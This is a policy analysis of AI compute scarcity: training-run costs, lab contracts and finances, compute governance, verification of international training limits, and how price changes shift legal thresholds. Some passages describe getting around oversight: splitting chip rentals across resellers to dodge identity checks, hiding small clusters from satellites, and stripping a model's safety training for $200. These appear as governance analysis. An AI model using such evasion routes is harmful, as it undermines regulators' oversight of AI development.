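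If a training run of 10^26 operations achieves 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, it takes 10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 70 million chip-hours.

| H100 rent per hour | Basis | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | one-year contract, October 2025 | $119 million |
| $2.35 | one-year contract, March 2026 | $165 million |
| $2.88 | illustrative rate for late 2026 | $202 million |

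The last rate lies between two index readings from late 2026, $2.74 in October and $3.10 in November.

The same run takes only 31 million chip-hours on B200s. Those hours would have cost $71 million in early March 2026 and $153 million in late April, according to Ornn's index.

An achieved speed of 40% may be optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. At 25%, the run takes 112 million chip-hours and costs $264 million at the March 2026 rent.

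### Experiments, staff and customers

Before the final run, a developer pays for experiments, failed runs, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. If a $165 million final run took a similar share of a developer's spending on research compute, that spending would total between $730 million and $1.7 billion.

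MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The example run would have cost about three quarters of Z.ai's total and more than all of MiniMax's.

Compute is the largest expense at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share was 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, while staff accounted for 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

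A leading lab spends far more on research than on any single model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, enough for about 36 training runs at $165 million each. If the price of renting compute rose by half, Anthropic would have to cut experiments or raise more money, but it could still train its next model.

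### Paying for years in advance

To finish in 90 days, the run needs about 32,500 H100s working together. A newcomer probably could not have rented that many at any price in March 2026, when SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

AI labs rent most of their chips on four- or five-year contracts, often for 50 or 100 megawatts. Fifty megawatts powers about 24,000 GB300s, and renting them for five years costs $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion at the rates Dylan Patel gave for August 2026. Smaller labs and startups have also begun to seek contracts longer than four years, and some have agreed to pay more than 20% in advance. For 50 megawatts, that would be at least $500 million to $750 million before training starts. The training run would occupy the chips for about 54 days, or 3% of the five-year contract.

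Neoclouds borrow against signed contracts, and lenders charge them less when the customer has an excellent credit rating. A hyperscaler therefore sometimes acts as guarantor by renting a neocloud's chips and reselling the computing time to a lab, keeping part of the revenue.

Anthropic's share prospectus shows what a leading lab can sign. The table gives its largest contracts with stated amounts, as Tom's Hardware lists them.

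| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five-year leases | only if a party defaults |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
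| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only for breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | in part, if Lambda fails to secure its site |

Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in Anthropic's computing commitments was either non-cancellable or payable even if the company did not use the computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

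Suppliers also help finance these purchases. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and investment firms fund a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment is sold, and Broadcom covers any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic owes $40 billion and the equipment sells for $20 billion, for example, Broadcom pays $9 billion (0.725 × 40 − 20) and the lenders lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. Few startups could persuade a supplier to take a comparable risk.

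Even Anthropic, which books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, reserved less than its customers wanted and had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this capacity was significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts and was a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss. A company with little revenue would have found such a mistake harder to absorb.

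### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total grew several-fold, so these companies must have bought roughly 72% or 73% of the new capacity. The earliest data are weak and cover Google's TPUs only from 2023, so the change since 2022 is uncertain.

Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Their stock grew from the equivalent of about 244,000 H100s at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, but the rest of the world's grew faster. These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for those is the equivalent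 of 660,000 H100s, which would raise China's share to about 9%.

The estimates group chips by the nationality of the company, but an American company's chips may be in another country. They also count chips when they are sold, which can be months before a data center starts using them.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of the chips they own for advertising, search or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers had for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The last column shows the example run's 70 million chip-hours divided by each developer's total.

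| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 59 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 114 hours |

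No developer would stop all its other work for one run, and chips in distant data centers are hard to use together. But the times show that a run of this size requires only a small share of a leading lab's capacity.

The five together used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves room for others, though perhaps not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years. Other developers would fall further behind the leaders, but everyone else would still have about twelve times as much compute as before. If total supply grew more slowly, as TSMC's building plans suggest, they would gain much less.

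The leading labs also depend on their competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer rival models. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceX's AI business, which trains the Grok models. Either side can end the deal at short notice from early 2027, so SpaceX could take back part of Anthropic's capacity.

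### Universities and governments

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main US program that gives academic researchers computing time and other resources. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through the 2026 fiscal year, according to CNAS, while hyperscalers planned to invest around $690 billion, about 23,000 times as much.

If NAIRR spent its whole $30 million budget renting H100s, it could rent them for 17.6 million hours at the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, but only 12.8 million hours at the March 2026 price of $2.35, a drop of 28%. CNAS wants Congress to increase the funding, since companies can absorb higher prices more easily than researchers can.

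European governments have put more money into their own machines. In 2025, the United Kingdom opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If its chips ran at the H100's speed, one gigafactory could finish the example run in about a month. Public buyers still need chips from the same suppliers, so higher prices for processors and memory reduce what a fixed fund can build.

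The table compares several kinds of buyer, with the run priced at $165 million. The university is hypothetical.

| Buyer | Resources | Access to chips | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $8.95 billion of compute in half a year | long contracts, mostly booked 12–18 months ahead | under 2% of that bill |
| MiniMax | $141 million of research compute in a year | cloud rental | 14 months of that budget |
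| University | 500 H100s | its own machines | 16 years |
| NAIRR | $30 million | public funds through one fiscal year | 18% of the cost |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | owned by the public sector | 18 months |

A government can borrow more cheaply than any startup and could sign a ten-year contract. The obstacle is political, because it would have to reserve most of a national supercomputer for one model or spend far more than public computing programs receive. Universities are more constrained, since grants rarely cover hundreds of millions of dollars or commitments of several years.

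Much useful research needs far less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop methods that were later adopted in leading open models. Developing FlashAttention, which speeds up language models by moving less data through memory, took an estimated 6.22 × 10^20 operations. At the speed assumed above, that is about 440 H100-hours, or roughly $1,000 of chip time. Higher rental prices will not keep a university from doing work like this, but they matter more when researchers need to test whether a method still works in a very large model.

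### Cheaper ways to reach the frontier

Custom chips let some developers avoid paying part of Nvidia's profit margin. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and Anthropic's largest compute commitment is for TPUs. Custom chips lower costs mainly for companies that can design them or order billions of dollars' worth. Google and Amazon also rent out their chips, but these need the same scarce wafers and memory as Nvidia's.

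Companies that follow the leaders can save on experiments by learning which methods work. They can also train on the answers of a better model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If following were much cheaper than leading, final training runs should take a larger share of research spending at a follower than at a leader. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

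Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are stronger evidence that high prices have not closed off advanced AI. Since January 2026 they have been about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. A university or startup can adapt one for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. But this access depends on developers continuing to train and release such models, and many of the best come from Chinese companies, which also face export controls.

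Albergotti argues that scarcity may help innovation by forcing companies to focus on their best ideas. That is plausible for OpenAI, which could close its video generator and move the chips to other products, but a startup that cannot get a cluster has no chips to move. Spare servers resold in late 2026 gave such companies more choice, but most came in blocks too small for a training run of this size.

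### Exclusion and delay

An older forecast by CNAS expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is a fourfold fall each year, from better algorithms and cheaper hardware together. If hardware stops getting cheaper, followers have to wait longer:

years of waiting = ln(cost today / budget) / ln(a / p)

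Here a is how many times fewer operations a model of the same ability needs after a year, and p is the price of an operation after a year as a multiple of today's. For a developer that can pay a tenth of today's cost, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives these waits:

| Price of an operation | Wait |
|---|---|
| Falls by a third a year | 1.5 years |
| Stays flat | 2.1 years |
| Rises 30% a year | 2.8 years |

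With a sixfold gain, the wait is about 1.0 years in the first case and 1.5 years in the last. Expensive hardware therefore delays smaller developers by several months to a little over a year. This assumes that their budgets stay the same and that they can rent the chips once they can afford them.

Developers that wait will reach only today's frontier, and the leaders will have moved past it by then. A smaller developer with a steady supply of chips can stay close behind, as the developers of open-weight models have done, and a government could join the leaders if it paid for a large enough cluster. Universities can't afford frontier runs whether an H100 rents for $1.70 or $2.88 an hour. The shortage can keep out a new company with a few hundred million dollars. Such a company could have paid for the example run at any of these rents, but to get the chips in the spring of 2026, it would have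 needed to reserve them a year earlier or commit to renting them for several years.

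## Does scarcity make computing power easier or harder to govern?

Scarcity makes computing power easier to govern for a few years, mainly because a buyer who can't get chips from one seller can't easily get them from another. In the longer run it makes governing harder, since high prices fund new suppliers and reward anyone who finds a way to use fewer chips or evade the rules. A shortage is also a poor substitute for a policy, because it slows careful and careless developers alike and the chips go to whoever can pay.

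### The case for compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for governing AI through compute, which is that compute is easier to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people developers also need. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's.

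The argument for governing AI through compute relies on four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Its supply chain is very concentrated, so a government can influence the whole market through a few companies.

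Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. They could direct computing power toward beneficial uses or change the overall pace of progress. They could also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a large run before the chips will carry it out. Sastry and colleagues focus on training because the use of a trained model is much harder to police. A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and thieves can copy it.

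Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets. Hackers might seize a remote off switch for chips, and a government that controls compute could use it to suppress dissent or favor well-connected companies. Compute rules also miss small models that may be dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting consumer chips and small-scale computing, and reviewing any controls regularly.

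Other things being equal, they expect compute governance to work better when a given AI ability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when developers have to use it in a large data center. Scarcity directly helps only by raising the cost. It may weaken the other two conditions, because expensive chips encourage developers to use fewer of them and to use whatever chips they can find in smaller facilities.

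### Finding the chips

Long contracts have made the largest buyers easier to see. For example, a regulator can estimate from Anthropic's share prospectus how much computing power the company will have for years ahead. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government could learn a lot by asking only them.

The rest of the market is harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to particular data centers. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined government could locate more of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search.

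High chip rents probably make computing power harder to govern. They keep old chips in use, often in older and smaller data halls, and they give developers that can't rent one large cluster a reason to link several small ones. In late 2026, rents reportedly rose for large blocks of well-connected chips and fell for small blocks. A good method of training across many sites would therefore save money and make a large run harder to notice.

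Subletting makes it harder to tell who is using a chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing directly, which would spare ordinary users. But some startups rented too many servers in 2026 and quietly sublet them. If a rule required a check on anyone who rents 10,000 chips, a buyer could rent 3,000 from each of four resellers and have 12,000 without signing a lease large enough to trigger the check. To catch this, the rule would have to cover resale and count each buyer's total across all sellers.

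### Refusing a chip

Refusing to supply a customer has much more effect when chips are scarce. If one cloud company turns a customer away when chips are plentiful, another will take the business. In March 2026, by contrast, many customers could not find chips even when they were willing to pay. CNAS concludes that scarcity gives the United States "greater leverage" over where chips go.

A seller also loses less by refusing a customer when another buyer is waiting, so it can impose conditions more easily. CoreWeave was able to ask small customers to commit for three years, and a company in that position could also ask for proof of identity or a description of the planned work without losing much business. But it has little commercial reason to do so unless the law requires it.

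A shortage also makes it more useful for governments to have priority over other buyers. Sastry and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act, a US law, lets the government place orders that suppliers must fill first. This power makes little difference when suppliers can fill every order promptly, but in 2026 it could have moved a public project ahead of companies that had waited a year.

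Scarcity also raises the payoff from breaking the rules. A buyer who can't get chips legally will pay more to anyone who can supply them, so a fine that deterred resale when chips were cheap may no longer work.

### Counting operations

A shortage may make counts of chips or operations less informative, though no harder to make, because expensive compute encourages developers to get more ability out of each operation. Sastry and colleagues note that this incentive was already very strong, so scarcity may add little to it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares the problem to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks every year.

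A recent dispute shows how hard it is to find one number that tracks a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an industry speed limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that later training can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

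Counting operations has a similar weakness, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. But Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models at any given time to keep needing the most compute. If so, regulators can still use a count to identify the few developers at the frontier, even after it is no longer a good measure of what their models can do.

### A concentrated supply chain

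These chips are scarce and their supply is concentrated because few companies can make them and none can expand quickly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this concentration an asset that governments should protect, because inspectors can track new chips much more easily when a handful of factories make them all.

High prices work against that advice because they reward new suppliers and give customers a reason to help them. CNAS reports that Elon Musk, for example, wants to build his own chip factories. But new suppliers are unlikely to spread leading-edge production widely before about 2030, because customers need years to change foundries.

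For governing compute, the location of new chip factories matters more than their number. At a minimum, Barnett wants governments to let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. A new Intel plant in Ohio would relieve the shortage and still be easy to inspect. A separate Chinese supply chain would not be easy to inspect unless China joined an agreement. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting a country off gives it more reason to build its own supply chain.

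### How a shortage differs from a policy

Sastry and colleagues expected that a legal limit on annual production of AI chips would raise prices, discourage investment in factories, and give the government no power to choose who gets the chips, apart from pricing some buyers out. The shortage of 2026 worked much like such a quota, except that high prices encouraged investment. The terms that suppliers are known to have demanded concerned credit, prepayment and contract length, not safety.

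A compute reserve would give a government more choice. It would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then sell or rent them at a pace it considered safe. In one version, the reserve fills half of each order and keeps the rest for at least six months. If buyers spend a little over $400 billion on AI chips in 2026, as SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply, holding back half of six months' orders would tie up about $100 billion.

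Sastry and colleagues warned that chips in a reserve would lose value as better ones appeared. In 2026, rents for several older chips rose instead, so a reserve might have made money by renting out its chips for approved work. But holding chips back would have worsened the shortage for everyone else, and officials would have had sweeping power over a whole industry.

Anthropic recently chose to delay the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The company delayed training while continuing its safety research, but a chip shortage can't be limited to particular work in this way. The post objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Access to the company's computing records would let a regulator check at least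 when the training run started.

### Does a shortage buy time?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that delay is useful mainly because safety work takes time. A shortage can slow that work too, because a fixed research grant buys fewer chip-hours when chip rental prices rise.

There is little sign so far that the shortage has slowed the leading developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. H100 rental prices began rising from their low that same month. METR is confident that faster growth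 in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

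Despite these findings, the shortage may still have had an effect. Anthropic might have advanced even faster with more chips, and it could reserve capacity that smaller rivals could not. Research done by AI also needs computing power, so a shortage could slow research more as AI does more of it. The earlier estimate of about seven months less progress over three years from rising prices is still plausible.

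A later glut of computing power could undo part of any delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens after a developer stops making its training runs larger for a while. Progress might resume at the old rate, in which case the whole delay would last, or it might catch up with where it would have been. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

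Catching up would be harder after a chip shortage than after a legal pause on training. During a pause, factories would keep making chips, and developers could use the accumulated stock as soon as the pause ended. A shortage would leave no such stock. If computing capacity grew 1.7-fold a year for two years instead of threefold, it would end up at about a third of the level it would otherwise have reached (2.89 / 9). To return to the threefold trend over the next two years, it would have to grow 5.3-fold a year, far faster than any forecast for new factories allows.

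Better algorithms would remain after the shortage ended, however, and developers could apply them to the new chips at once. A glut would also spread chips among more owners, because sellers with spare stock would be less selective about buyers. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers. Governments could adopt that rule more easily while demand for chips still exceeds supply.

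### Does it matter who makes the chips?

One skeptical argument is that policy on chip production, such as subsidies for domestic factories, matters less than governments think. If AI advances very quickly, factories begun now will open too late to affect who leads. If it advances gradually, chips will end up wherever people can use them most profitably, and most of the benefit will go to the countries that adopt AI most widely. A ban on trading chips would then work like a large tax, raising the price without stopping the trade.

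Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that this treats chips too much like oil. No oil company has ever had a monopoly like ASML's on EUV machines. SMEE, China's main attempt at making its own lithography machines, has almost no market share after 23 years. Grunewald also says that a 2025 change to the rules on selling chips could affect Chinese AI models by 2027, while a change to the rules on chipmaking equipment would take until about 2030. He thinks owning chips also affects who can train the strongest models and who can rely on access to them.

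The skeptic has since accepted that export controls probably matter, but still doubts that production policy does. The shortage supports that doubt, because a factory begun in late 2026 would not reach full output until around 2030, too late to help anyone who expects the decisive developments before then. But long contracts and reserved capacity kept chips from going freely to the highest bidder, so control over supply matters more than the skeptical argument assumes.

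### Verification and international limits

The strictest proposals would limit training worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the last section, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 operations.

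Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier training takes thousands of them. They also warn that supply chain bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^25 operations. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would ban those above 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to monitor known chips and track new ones as long as only a few companies make chips, memory and EUV machines. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first.

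Satellites can usually spot a site with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. The table combines these sizes with the median asking price for new H100 servers in 2026 and the time each cluster would need to reach the proposed limits.

| Hidden cluster | Cost | Can satellites find it? | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
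|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | $406 million | usually | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | $41 million | unlikely | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | $4 million | no | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

High prices do little to stop a government from cheating. Even if chips cost twice as much, a government could break the 10^24 limit in a month for about $80 million, using a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Scarcity helps more by making it hard to buy 1,000 chips without anyone noticing. The 10^27 limit is much easier to enforce, but it allows training runs ten times as large as the example run in the last section.

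Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit on training compute less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in 1.1 to 4.2 years. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, therefore wants to restrict some AI research as well as training.

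Other recent work deals with chips that inspectors already know about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and looks for methods that could be ready within about a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors will know about large clusters but that a cheater might have small secret ones. The cheater would want to use the monitored clusters too and disguise the work, and a shortage strengthens that incentive because other chips are hard to get.

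*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring rival countries to trust the same chips. This should work whether chips are scarce or plentiful, but only at sites that inspectors can reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many of the tools international proposals need, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, are not yet reliable enough.

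Scarcity would also slow the spread of such mechanisms, because manufacturers can build them only into new chips. If total capacity grows g-fold a year and owners retire nothing, the share of capacity with the mechanism after n years is 1 − 1/g^n. After two years, that share is 89% if capacity triples each year, but only 65% if it grows 1.7-fold. The A100s and H100s that owners are keeping in service would also stay outside the system for longer.

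Two of the eight proposals, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also cap chip production. A cap would keep chips scarce after today's shortage ends, so hidden clusters would remain hard to assemble. It would also keep prices high for universities and other small users, unless governments reserved part of the permitted output for them.

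## What do prices do to legal thresholds set in operations or dollars?

A threshold in operations applies to the same sizes of training run whatever the price of compute, although fewer developers can afford to reach it when prices rise. A threshold in dollars applies to smaller training runs when prices rise and exempts larger ones when prices fall. Nearly all the laws in force set their thresholds in operations, so the shortage has changed their reach only a little. The bigger problem with these laws is that some of the best models of 2026 were trained with too few operations to cross the American threshold.

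### The thresholds and their duties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training a model above that threshold must publish a report on each new one by its release, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for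 managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use of their models. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, uses the same two numbers and imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

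The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and report incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a risk plan and a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A separate federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely borrows the states' definitions but adds a revenue test for ordinary frontier developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

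The best-known dollar threshold was in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists its main duties as safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no operations threshold. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

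Anthropic (2026) has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for developers with large revenues or research budgets, and has sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the idea, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Operations | Test in dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | yearly revenue over $500 million, for the stricter duties | in force |
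| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | yearly revenue over $500 million | enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | revenue and AI spending, for the two higher tiers | in committee |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | yearly AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | proposal |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | vetoed |
| Michigan HB 4668 | none | $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | bill |

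### Who reaches a threshold in operations

A training run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, costs about $12 million to $20 million, a tenth of the earlier estimate for 10^26, so many more companies can afford one. At the 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, a startup with $15 million for training could have bought 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. At $2.88 an hour, the same budget buys 7.4 × 10^24, which is below it.

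Lawmakers expected prices to fall. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that cheaper computing and growing investment could push more and more models over California's threshold, which is one reason the law requires a yearly review. How soon that happens depends on prices. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35, $100 million bought about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the price of an operation fell by a third each year, the same budget would reach the threshold of 10^26 in 15 months. If the price rose 30% a year, the budget would buy only 2.8 × 10^25 after three years.

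This matters less for the stricter American duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such companies can usually pay for a run of 10^26 operations at any of these rental prices.

SB 53 also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach the threshold at about half the cost.

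### How far a dollar threshold moves

Reversing the earlier formula for chip-hours gives the number of operations that a dollar threshold allows. For H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a threshold of $100 million corresponds to these sizes:

| Rent per hour | Basis | Largest exempt run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | October 2025 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| $2.35 | March 2026 | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| $2.88 | illustrative rate for late 2026 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

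A training run of 6 × 10^25 operations would have cost $72 million at the first rent and $121 million at the last. Under a law with only a dollar test, only the developer paying the higher rent would have any duties, even though both developers trained the same model.

The number of operations that a fixed dollar threshold buys changes faster on newer chips. At Ornn's B200 rents, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations in early March 2026 and 6.5 × 10^25 in late April, a fall of more than half in six weeks. No legislature could amend a threshold fast enough to keep up with such changes.

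SB 1047 partly addressed this by valuing computing at the average market price of cloud compute when the work began, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers could not have avoided the threshold by owning their chips or holding an old, cheap contract, and later changes in rents would not have affected the valuation. But the average price is unclear, because hyperscalers charge several times as much as the cheapest neoclouds. The $100 million threshold equals 7.1 × 10^25 operations if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and 2.0 × 10^25 if it rents for $7.

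A model had to meet both of SB 1047's tests, so high prices could not have extended the bill to runs below 10^26 operations, but low prices could have exempted runs above that threshold. At Ornn's B200 rents, a run slightly above 10^26 operations would have been exempt in early March 2026 but not in late April. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. If the agency had lowered the operations threshold while the $100 million threshold stayed the same, the price of cloud computing would have determined in most cases whether a model was covered.

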